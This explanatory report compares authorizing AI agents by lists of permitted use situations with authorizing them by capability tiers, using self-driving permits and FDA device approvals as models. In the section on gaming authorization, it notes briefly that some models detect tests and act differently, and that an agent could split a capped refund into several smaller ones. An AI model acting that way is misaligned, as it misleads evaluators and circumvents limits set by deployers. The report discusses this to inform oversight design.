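# Authorizing AI Agents by Listed Use Situation or by Capability Tier

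## What are the two ways of authorizing an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions toward a goal over many steps, using tools, with limited human supervision. Its tools are other software it can operate, such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment service. Authorization is permission for an agent to act. It can come from a regulator, the company that developed the agent, or the deployer, which is the organization that uses it.

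There are two main ways to authorize an AI agent. The first is to list the situations in which an agent may work and set conditions for each. The second is to sort AI models into tiers by capability and set safeguards for each tier, which apply wherever people use the model. Regulators of self-driving cars and medical devices mostly use lists, while the big AI companies base their own safety policies on tiers.

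The word "agent" is used more loosely than the definition above suggests. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted meaning. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition centers on a language model directing its own process and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international expert report, adds planning, uncertain outcomes along the way and "little to no human oversight". All three describe action with little supervision, which makes permission a pressing matter. A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only after a person acts on it, but an agent may send money before anyone can intervene.

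### Ability, permission and autonomy

Capability is what a system can do, and autonomy is how far it works without a person's involvement. Both differ from authorization, which is what the system is permitted to do. For example, a clerk may know how to transfer all the money in a company's bank account but still need a signature for any payment over a thousand euros.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the same idea to agents at the oil company ExxonMobil. A reviewer there rates what a system could do, and that rating caps its autonomy. The reviewer then picks a level at or below the cap, depending on how much harm an error could do, whether someone could reverse it, and who would answer for it. One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. It could run the whole job alone, but a person approves the consequential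 repairs because a bad one can corrupt other data downstream. Another system helps engineers who go through some 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, since nobody can undo a wrong equipment choice once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show that a company can give an agent less autonomy than it could handle and still find a use for it. However, Zheng and colleagues do not report error rates for either system with and without the restriction, so it is unclear how much harm the restrictions prevented.

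Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as a design decision in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. An agent that can use only a calculator might run all day unsupervised, while one with dozens of tools might stop and ask before every step. They also accept that a fairly weak agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. This is hard to reconcile with ExxonMobil's ceiling, which rules out high autonomy for agents with a low capability rating. Feng and colleagues seem closer to ordinary practice here. If a weak system can safely run alone in a narrow enough setting, a rating of its general ability is not enough to decide what it should be allowed to do.

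A rating is also not enough to decide whether to authorize a strong system. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) points out that the same language model can serve as an assistant that only reads records or as an agent that changes them, and that tests of the model alone cannot justify either use. The framework requires three things, none of which implies the others: evidence that the technical controls work; permission under law, contract and company policy; and a named decision-maker who accepts the remaining risk.

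### The two methods as rules

Take an agent that issues refunds for an online retailer. It may refund up to 200 euros at a time to verified customers, and up to 5,000 euros a day in all. It records every refund in a log. As an entry on a situation list, that might read:

- Task: refund a customer's payment for an order.
- Setting: the retailer's own web shop, and customers whose identity the shop has verified.
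- Tools: read access to order records, and the refund function.
- Limits: 200 euros per refund, 5,000 euros per day.
- Conditions: a log entry for every refund; an employee handles anything outside these terms.

An agent may take an action only if some entry covers it in every respect. The entry does not cover a refund of 210 euros or a refund of 50 euros to an unverified customer. It also does not cover a 20-euro voucher, because it does not list vouchers. More formal proposals have much the same parts. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes the permitted actions, the subject areas in which the agent may reason, safety properties that must hold in every run, and a level of autonomy. Cuneo and colleagues add an expiry date for the mandate and terms for revoking it.

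Software that enforces such entries is already on sale. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a manual from Amazon's cloud business, uses a refund tool as its example. One rule permits a refund if the user is John and the amount is under 500 dollars. The software denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides a rule that permits it. The software checks only the user, the tool, and the details of each request, so a daily cap needs another component to keep the running total.

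Some conditions resist a yes-or-no check. The shop's database can establish whether a customer has passed verification, but whether the goods arrived broken may depend on how a model reads an email. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) deals with this by probability. An agent may take action *a* only if

Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and the required probability α never falls as severity rises. The retailer might accept 90 percent certainty for a 10-euro refund and insist on 99 percent for one of 200 euros (the figures are only for illustration). Inside the permitted area the agent acts, at its edge it must ask, and outside it must escalate or abstain.

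An agent's permission can also depend on conditions outside the agent. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent whose permission is based on tests in normal markets. A severe disruption makes those tests irrelevant, so the agent must make smaller trades or only recommend them, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Shajari has tested the mechanism in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker, so for now it is a working design for only one field.

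In a tier system, someone measures a model's ability and assigns it to a tier according to which capability thresholds it has reached. Each tier requires a fixed set of safeguards. Once the developer has those in place, people may use the model for any purpose that no rule forbids.

The tests focus on abilities that could do great damage in almost anyone's hands. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the European Union's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models, which requires every participating developer to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable partly by using capability tiers, and adds a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in the tests and later gains in ability.

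Under this method, the refund agent gets its permission without anyone having to consider refunds. The developer tests the underlying model, finds, for example, that it falls below the threshold for dangerous cyber ability, applies the standard safeguards and releases it. The retailer then accepts the developer's terms of use and connects the model to the refund function.

The two methods also require updates after different changes. If the retailer raises the limit from 200 to 2,000 euros, the list needs a new entry, but the model's tier stays the same. If the developer releases a much stronger model, the tier system requires new tests, but the entry above would authorize the new model too, because it doesn't specify a model version, which a careful author would add. Cuneo and colleagues treat a change of model as grounds for reassessment, along with changes to tools, data, scale or authority.

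### What each method does by default

Any set of rules written in advance will leave some cases out. An agent authorized by a list of situations is not allowed to act in those cases, while an agent authorized by capability tier is.

Computer security has long favoured refusing by default, because people notice a wrongful refusal more easily than a wrongful permission. If the retailer forgets to list refunds for gift cards, customers complain and someone fixes the entry by the end of the week. If a list of bans omits a harmful use, nothing looks wrong until the harm occurs, and perhaps not even then. The AWS manual contains a small example, apparently by accident. The stated requirement is refunds of "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts under $500, so the software would refuse a refund of exactly $500, and John would notice. An equally small mistake in a rule that forbids large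 refunds could let the money out without anyone noticing.

Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, points out that this argument assumes refusing an action leaves things in a safe state. That is mostly true for refunds, where the customer waits a day for an employee. But a self-driving car that meets thick fog at motorway speed is still moving after it refuses to drive on. Permits for such systems therefore need a fallback, a way to stop safely or hand over to a person.

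Refusing unlisted uses by default also blocks thousands of harmless uses of a general-purpose model that nobody will ever list. A tier system allows them without a separate application for each. This is probably the best argument for permission as the default, and it is strongest where a mistake would do little harm.

A list of uses can come with either default, allowing unlisted uses or refusing them. The EU's AI Act lists prohibited practices, including certain kinds of manipulation, and leaves other uses open. Its Annex III lists eight areas of use, including the administration of justice and access to education, that bring extra duties. An agent in one of these areas can still go on the market, but its provider must meet requirements on risk management, accuracy and robustness, which begin to apply in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. The refund agent would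 most likely fall outside all eight areas, so its provider would not have those duties. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models depend partly on the models' capability. From here on, "situation list" means only a list of permitted uses with refusal as the default, so neither of the Act's lists is one.

### Why training compute stands in for ability

Measuring a model's ability takes time, and nobody can do it until the model exists, so lawmakers have often used training compute as a substitute. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which extra rules apply. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is treated as posing a systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. A 2023 US executive order required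 developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, makes a largely practical case for using training compute as the substitute. As training compute grows, a model's prediction errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve. The developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and others can verify it afterwards. A high threshold spares universities and small companies because training runs of that size cost millions of dollars. The case is weakest in linking prediction errors to useful or dangerous abilities, which can appear abruptly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero at arithmetic until results jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

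Training compute also becomes a less accurate substitute for capability over time. The article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about two and a half years, with no loss of ability. Improvements after the main training run can be equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Small specialized models can fall below any practical compute threshold. When researchers set a drug-discovery tool called MegaSyn to search for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

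Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, puts more weight on what happens after release. A model can reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, and builders can give it tools and a memory. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might take only 10^24 if the model gets enough extra computation in use. The figures are illustrative, but the EU and US thresholds would both miss such a case because neither counts computation in use. The problem is worse for agents, whose ability depends partly on how builders assemble them. At ExxonMobil, the data-repair system as a whole rated one capability level above each of the agents inside it. Ansari and the journal article both recommend compute as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve proper tests, and it seems unlikely to support more than that.

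### Three tests of a method

The main criteria for comparing the two methods are how each handles unforeseen situations, how well its evidence generalizes, and how easily someone can game it.

A customer asks the refund agent to send her money to a charity instead of back to her card. No entry covers this, so under a list the agent declines or calls an employee, while under a tier system it may go ahead unless a rule forbids it. Cases are harder when an entry fits the request but circumstances have changed. If thieves take over a few hundred verified accounts, every refund they request may meet all of the entry's conditions.

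Generalization matters because people test an agent in one place and use it in another. Gardhouse and colleagues recount how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The first trial, in 2025, lost money. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system was then tried at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a PlayStation. This is a single case with older models, but anyone who had authorized the system based on the office trial would have misjudged how it would perform at the newspaper. More systematic evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few evaluations of agents' reliability and no common standard for them, and warned that some faults may appear only in real use.

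The people involved or the AI system itself can game the authorization. A retailer can describe a risky deployment in the same words as a listed one. A developer can keep a model under a threshold by making a half-hearted effort at elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do in testing. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on the same report, some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, which undermines the evidence for a list entry as much as the evidence for a tier. An agent can also use simpler tricks, such as getting around a limit on single refunds by issuing three refunds of 200 euros to a customer who is owed 600.

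## How do self-driving car permits define where a system may operate?

A self-driving car permit resembles the refund agent's entry but specifies roads and weather instead of customers and payments. Its central term is the operational design domain (ODD). Standard J3016, from the engineering society SAE International, defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". According to a note in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from Britain's standards body, BSI, these conditions may include the environment, location, time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. Because the definition applies to single features, one car can have several ODDs, such as one for motorways and another for parking.

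An ODD describes what engineers built, and it limits what a car may do only when a regulator ties a permit to it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does this. Its *Express Terms*, the December 2025 draft of the state's current rules, bars driving in autonomous mode on public roads by default, allowing it only as state law and the rules permit.

### An example of an ODD

The usual headings are roads, speed, weather, light, other traffic and connectivity, which means the signals a car needs from outside, such as satellite positioning. The ODD of an imaginary robotaxi might read:

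- Area: a mapped zone of 40 square miles in one city.
- Roads: paved public streets with a posted limit of 45 mph or less; no motorways.
- Speed: up to 45 mph, or 30 mph in rain.
- Weather: dry or light rain; no snow or ice; visibility of at least 500 feet.
- Light: day or night, but at night only on streets with working lamps.
- Other traffic: cars, cyclists and pedestrians; no streets where police are directing traffic by hand.
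- Connectivity: satellite positioning, and a mobile data link to the operator's staff.

The car must meet all seven conditions at once. It may not enter an unlit street at night, even in perfect weather. If fog comes down during a trip, the car is outside its operational design domain (ODD), even if it hasn't moved, and needs a fallback, such as a safe stop.

Some lines also depend on others, since rain lowers the top speed and darkness rules out some streets. This makes an ODD hard to test. If each of the seven lines had only four possible values, there would be 4^7, or 16,384, combinations, more than anyone will test separately. The manufacturer has to argue that its results from the combinations it tested also apply to the rest.

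The car has to use its own sensors to check some of its conditions, whereas the refund agent can check a database. For example, the car must determine from its sensors whether visibility has dropped below 500 feet, and fog may also impair those sensors.

### How the ODD differs from the SAE levels

J3016 is better known for its six levels of driving automation. These divide the work of driving between a person and the system:

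| Level | Who drives | Who takes over when the system cannot go on | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or momentary help | The person | None |
| 1 | The person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The person | Limited |
| 2 | The person supervises, while the system steers and controls speed | The person | Limited |
| 3 | The system | The person, when the system asks | Limited |
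| 4 | The system | The system | Limited |
| 5 | The system | The system | Unlimited |

The legal line usually falls between levels 2 and 3. UN Regulation No. 171, on driver assistance, explains that only systems at level 3 or above may let the driver disengage from driving, because only they can manage every situation reasonably expected within their operational design domain. California's permits likewise cover levels 3 to 5, which gives a company some reason to call its product driver assistance, which needs no such permit. At level 3 a person must still be ready to respond. Hogan Lovells' *The road to autonomous vehicles* (2021) calls this person the "fallback-ready user", who becomes the driver during fallback.

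A car's automation level gives almost no information about where it can drive. A shuttle that circles a campus at 15 mph and a robotaxi that crosses a city at night may both be level 4, although the robotaxi's job is far harder. A level 3 system for fast motorways may need more skill than the level 4 shuttle. The levels measure autonomy, so they would make poor capability tiers. A permit needs both the level, which determines who is responsible for driving, and the operational design domain (ODD), which defines the conditions under which the system may drive.

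### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle standards voted for the first worldwide rules on automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5). One set, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve a type of vehicle before its sale and recognize one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, has much the same content but falls under a separate treaty, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

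Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the regulation would probably enter into force in about a month, which was too early for No. 185. The GTR needs a further step in each country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, explains that members of the treaty that covers GTRs are expected to start bringing all or part of a GTR into national law, and must give notice if they find they cannot.

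The ODD conditions a manufacturer must declare are fairly close to the list above. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's account of the draft GTR, lists geographic limits, road types, road conditions and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the car will meet. The UN has also been drafting guidance on how to apply both sets of rules. One proposal, in *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would have the safety case cover dependencies between particular values, such as "rain" and "30 mph", as well as between headings such as weather and speed.

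Within its ODD, the system must drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver". The rules do not quantify this standard. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the GTR but objected that nobody can currently measure the standard, because the text neither defines the human driver nor explains how to demonstrate equivalence. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's admission that the data, methods and metrics for such standards "do not yet exist". Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the competent driver as a general comparator, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, and does not presume that any one approach is better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions of a competent driver.

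The Alliance would rather have manufacturers show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Its objection that the current wording is vague seems right. The proposed replacement avoids the question of which human to compare with, but it is no easier to measure.

Either standard is easier to meet in a narrow ODD. A robotaxi that never drives in snow does not have to match a careful driver in snow. The Alliance observes that manufacturers already have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, since a loose definition gives them more to validate. This holds as long as testing is expensive and regulators examine the results closely. If an assessor accepted weak evidence for a broad ODD, manufacturers would have an incentive to define it loosely.

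To seek approval, the manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the robotaxi, one claim might be that it stops for pedestrians on lit streets at night. The argument would cover how the car detects people and how much distance it needs to stop, and the evidence would come from simulation, closed tracks and public roads. The rules require all three kinds of testing because none is enough alone. A simulation, for example, can run thousands of near-collisions but may misrepresent how a wet jacket looks to a sensor. Manufacturers must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards, and submit it to audits.

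The rules on how far an assessor may probe a declared ODD are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) would let the assessor name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. These tests could take place within the ODD or at its boundaries, and might also examine what the car does as it leaves the ODD or once it is outside. This power would be useful because a manufacturer who picks both the boundary and the tests can easily leave the hardest part of the boundary untested. The draft gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date.

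After approval, manufacturers must monitor their cars in service, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. The cars carry a data recorder for this purpose. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and this monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach depends heavily on the people who assess the safety cases, and the Alliance doubts that any country can yet do so in the depth the GTR expects. The Alliance has an interest in lighter review, but a regulator without enough specialists would still largely have to trust the manufacturer's argument.

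### California's permits, step by step

California's new autonomous vehicle rules became final on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must go through three phases in order. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives the mileage for the two testing phases. A heavy vehicle is one rated at 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more.

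1. Testing with a driver. A test driver sits in the driver's seat, watches the road and the system, and must be able to take over immediately. The minimum is 50,000 miles for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one.
2. Driverless testing. The driver's seat may be empty. The manufacturer must complete the same distance again.
3. Deployment. The manufacturer may offer the vehicle commercially once the DMV has given public notice and found that testing shows no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death.

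Companies must therefore drive a total of 100,000 miles with light vehicles, or a million with heavy ones, before driverless deployment. At least 200,000 of the million must be in California, according to Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, so a truck company can drive most of its miles elsewhere. Low-speed vehicles have separate minimums. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services.

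These distances are too short to establish whether a truck is less deadly than a human driver. Crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, or about 0.01 people per million miles, so even a perfect record over the required distance would provide very little evidence. The mileage can expose frequent faults, such as poor braking or errors at junctions, but the DMV has to rely on the safety case for rare and severe events.

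California now requires a safety case for every permit, covering at least 14 areas. The DMV may bring in outside experts to evaluate it. Manufacturers must explain how their evidence supports the case, but they do not have to submit all of it, because it may be "highly technical and voluminous", according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the official explanation of the rules. This keeps the file to a readable size, but the DMV may never see a weak test unless it knows to ask about it. Covington notes that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk", which leaves the DMV wide discretion over who gets or loses a permit.

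A permit covers the operation that the manufacturer described, and changing that operation can require a new approval. The rules list seven such changes, including changes to the level of automation and the days of operation. If a company has permission to test without a driver from Monday to Friday and wants to add Saturdays, it must apply for a modified permit and meet additional requirements for mileage, the safety case and paperwork. Approval of the change restarts the driverless testing permit's two-year term.

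The rule makes every extension burdensome, which should discourage casual ones. It might also lead manufacturers to request a broader ODD at the start so that they bear the burden only once. Carmakers raised a similar worry about the UN rules, and the Alliance wants small ODD changes to be allowed without full recertification. But it is hard to decide which changes are small. Even adding Saturdays could matter, because a city's streets have more drunk pedestrians late on a Saturday night than on a Tuesday afternoon.

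When public safety requires it, the DMV can also limit a fleet's size, its speed, where it operates or the weather it drives in. If a robotaxi company's cars kept braking hard in heavy rain, for example, the DMV could keep them off the road in such weather and leave the rest of the service running. This is one of the more attractive features of a situation list, because a regulator who could only suspend the whole permit might hesitate to act on a limited fault.

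To use that power well, the DMV needs to know where cars get into trouble, and the new rules change the information it receives. Manufacturers used to report every disengagement, meaning each time the automated mode switched off, even if a test driver had taken over as a precaution. The DMV decided that these reports gave little insight into safety. It now wants to know when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or loss of performance stops the system from driving reliably. The new reports should include fewer irrelevant events, but they may also leave out ordinary handovers at the edge of the ODD. A count of those handovers would help show whether a company had set the boundary in a sensible place.

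### How one company widened its ODD

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has expanded its service in stages. It opened driverless rides to the public in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and in March 2024 the commission extended this to Los Angeles and to freeways at up to 65 mph. Waymo was more cautious than its permit required and did not offer freeway trips to ordinary passengers until November 2025, 20 months after it was allowed to.

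Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and found 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. The company was evaluating its own system, but the distance is more than 500 times what California requires of a light vehicle before deployment. All of those miles were driven before Waymo opened its freeway service to the public, so the comparison is good evidence of safety on the city streets in Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) but weak evidence of safety on the freeways.

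### How detailed a list can be

California's DMV proposed to keep driverless heavy trucks off most local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, and to make manufacturers file a list of every route and local road they meant to use. Companies objected that these lists would be burdensome to maintain, especially as their operations grew. The DMV agreed and dropped the route-filing requirement.

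It kept the general restriction, reasoning that residential neighbourhoods, school zones and city centres are complex places to drive. A driverless truck may use a 25 mph road only if the road permits vehicles of its weight and lies on a direct route between places such as depots, shippers' premises, distribution centres and fuelling stations. A "direct route" is the most efficient path between two such places. It must be roughly linear or make geographical sense, and may not include detours or stops except for legal compliance, safety or servicing.

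The list of routes would have been easier to check, because a police officer could look up whether a street was on it. But it would have gone out of date every time a truck company gained a customer or a warehouse moved. The general rule covers a new warehouse on the day it opens, without any filing, but someone has to interpret it. If a truck takes a 25 mph street past a school to save four minutes, the company may call that the most efficient path, while the DMV may think the longer road makes more geographical sense.

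The DMV moved much of its checking from before the trip to after it when it dropped the list. The department plans to rely on safety cases, monthly or quarterly data, and its power to demand information about incidents. This is reasonable if the department can use the data to find unsafe routes before someone gets hurt, but the rules are too new to tell whether it can.

The refund agent's entry also covers a class, "customers whose identity the shop has verified", instead of naming each customer. An entry can define a class and still forbid everything outside it, so how much work listing takes depends heavily on how the author describes the situations. A class works well when a database can determine who belongs to it, but less well when membership depends on the meaning of a word like "direct".

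California does list individual places for emergencies. Under the same rules, a local official can declare a zone around a fire or a shooting, and the manufacturer must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. The official may identify the place by a street address or a single junction. Listing such specific places is practical because there are only a few at a time, and each entry expires when the emergency ends.

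## How do medical-device approvals limit a product to stated uses?

A medical-device approval limits the diseases and patients for which a company may sell its product, much as a self-driving permit limits where and in what conditions a car may drive. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants device approvals, and its limits apply mainly to the seller. A doctor may use an authorized device in ways the FDA never reviewed, but a robotaxi may not leave its ODD at a passenger's request.

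### Intended use and indications for use

US rules describe a device's purpose at two levels. FDA's 2017 guidance *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* defines intended use as "the general purpose of the device or its function". The indications for use are more specific and state which disease or condition the device is for, and in which patients. For example, a system's intended use might be to find disease in photographs of the retina, while its indications for use cover one disease in adults with diabetes.

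Before a device goes on sale, the FDA generally judges its intended use from the proposed labels and instructions. After that, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lets the agency consider other evidence, including what the company's representatives say. If a salesperson tells clinics that the retinal system also detects glaucoma, the company may have created a new intended use, even if the labels and instructions haven't changed.

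How much evidence the FDA wants depends on the risk. Class I devices, such as bandages, carry the least risk, and most need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate risks (infusion pumps, for example) and class III the highest, such as implanted pacemakers. There are three main routes to market:

- 510(k) notification, which takes its name from a section of the law. The manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Most class II devices that need review take this route, although a long chain of predicates can end far from the original evidence.
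- De Novo classification, for a new kind of device with low or moderate risk and no predicate. The FDA puts it in class I or II and can write "special controls", which later devices of the same kind must also meet.
- Premarket approval, which class III devices typically need, according to FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014). The manufacturer has to prove that its own device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

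### Which changes need a new submission

A manufacturer that wants to change a 510(k) device decides whether the change requires a new submission to the FDA. It does if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. Otherwise the manufacturer records its reasoning, which an inspector can later ask to see.

A manufacturer will likely need a new 510(k) to add a disease or a distinct group of patients to a device's stated uses. It will likely need one to sell a prescription device over the counter too, because ordinary buyers may need different instructions than doctors do. It can usually change an over-the-counter device to prescription-only, or drop one of three authorized indications, without a submission. The same approach makes sense for an AI agent's situation list, because the evidence for a wide permission normally covers a narrower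 one.

Using a device in a new setting can also require a new submission. In the FDA's examples, moving a device from the operating theatre to the recovery room may change little, since professionals supervise both, but moving it from hospital to home or into an ambulance is more likely to need a new submission. Changing a leaflet's instruction from "use when symptoms occur" to "use once a day" can widen the indication too, because the device then treats healthy people.

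The manufacturer must compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, rather than the version just before it. Several small changes can therefore require a new submission together even if none would alone. A permit for an AI agent would need a similar rule, because the deployer may adjust the agent's prompts and tools every week.

### How an indication matches its trial

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorized in any field of medicine. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist. No doctor has to read the images. The maker has since renamed the product LumineticsCore.

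*IDx-DR*, a copy of the FDA's decision published by the consultancy Innolitics, gives the device's indication, or stated use. Almost every phrase in the indication corresponds to a feature of the main trial. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues ran that trial with funding from the manufacturer and reported it in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018).

| Words in the indication | Matching feature of the trial |
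|---|---|
| "health care providers" | Existing staff at 10 primary care practices took the photographs. None had photographed eyes before, and they had four hours of training. |
| "automatically detect" | The software produced each result without a doctor's reading. An outside firm locked the software before the trial. |
| "more than mild diabetic retinopathy" | Expert readers used the same cut-off to decide who had the disease. |
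| "adults diagnosed with diabetes" | Participants were at least 22 years old and met standard criteria for diabetes. |
| "not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy" | The trial enrolled only people with no earlier diagnosis. |
| "Topcon NW400" | Every practice used this camera for the software's images. |

The indication does not name a setting. The trial tested the system in primary care, and the FDA requires the label to describe the clinical environment used for testing. An eye hospital could still use the system within its indication, although the trial included none.

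The trial enrolled 900 people in 2017. After the software produced its result, a certified photographer took wider, three-dimensional pictures of each participant's eyes and a scan of the central retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs without knowing the software's result. Because they had better images, they could detect disease that was not visible in the images the software used.

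The researchers could compare both results for 819 participants. The software caught 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and missed 25. It cleared 556 of the 621 who did not have it, a specificity of 89.5 percent, and sent the other 65 to a specialist. The researchers had recruited extra high-risk patients partway through, and their statistical model gave a final sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a final specificity of 90.7 percent.

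After discussions with the FDA, the company had set goals of 85 percent for sensitivity and 82.5 percent for specificity. Both results exceeded those goals, though sensitivity did so only narrowly. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent, so the true figure could be below the goal. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity under 75 percent. Another 40 participants had no complete expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7 percent.

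The software could not judge the images of another 33 people, 10 of whom had the disease. The label requires staff to retest such patients at once or refer them to a specialist. This fallback is safe as long as the patient keeps the appointment.

The trial excluded people with blurred vision or floaters, but the 2018 indication did not mention symptoms. The maker's current label, Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, lists visual symptoms as a reason not to use the system. The label must also tell patients that the software does not look for glaucoma. In the trial, the software gave negative results to six people with signs that can point to glaucoma, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that two of them had some form of it. Those two got a correct result for retinopathy, but they could easily have mistaken it for a finding that their eyes were healthy.

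### Why the indication names a camera

There are good reasons to name a single camera model. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97 percent sensitivity on laboratory images, about ten points higher than in the practices. The result in the practices was probably lower partly because the reference standard was harder and partly because ordinary staff took the pictures.

Later the company adapted its software to a cheaper handheld camera that captures a smaller area of the retina at lower contrast. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, tested this version on 626 people at eight practices and found a sensitivity of 81.5 percent and a specificity of 82.2 percent. Among 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, the software missed 14, mostly because the damage lay outside the picture. Expert readers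 who saw only the same pictures missed those 14 and nine more. The patients differed between the two trials, so the camera may not explain the whole drop, but nobody could have learned the new figures from the old trial.

A strict list also has a drawback here, because holding out for the better camera could leave many people untested. The 2024 paper cites an estimate that only 15 percent of people with diabetes get regular eye examinations. It calculates that the handheld version would find more disease overall if it reached 7 percent more patients than the original. A regulator can take this into account by adding a second entry with its own evidence and error rates. The indication for EyeArt, a rival system, names two Canon cameras as well as the NW400.

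### Approving changes in advance

Requiring frequent submissions works poorly for software, which developers may want to update every few weeks. In 2021, IDx-DR needed a new clearance for an update that included a new user interface, although the indication stayed the same. In December 2022, Congress partly addressed this problem by authorizing predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and if the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

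Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan for an AI device has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a retinal system might plan to retrain it twice a year on new images from the same camera. The protocol could require at least 87 percent sensitivity on images the software has never seen, with no loss of specificity. If a new version fails, the old one stays in use. A plan can also cover software that updates itself automatically.

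A predetermined change control plan cannot take a device outside its intended use. In draft guidance for devices in general, the FDA added that changes should normally stay within the device's indications for use too. In RAPS's *FDA official discusses use cases, limits*, an FDA official complained that some companies "shoot for the moon" and try to change the intended use. The plan also doesn't cover improvements that nobody thought of at the start. In *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), IMDRF, a forum of device regulators, expects most revisions of a plan to need authorization themselves.

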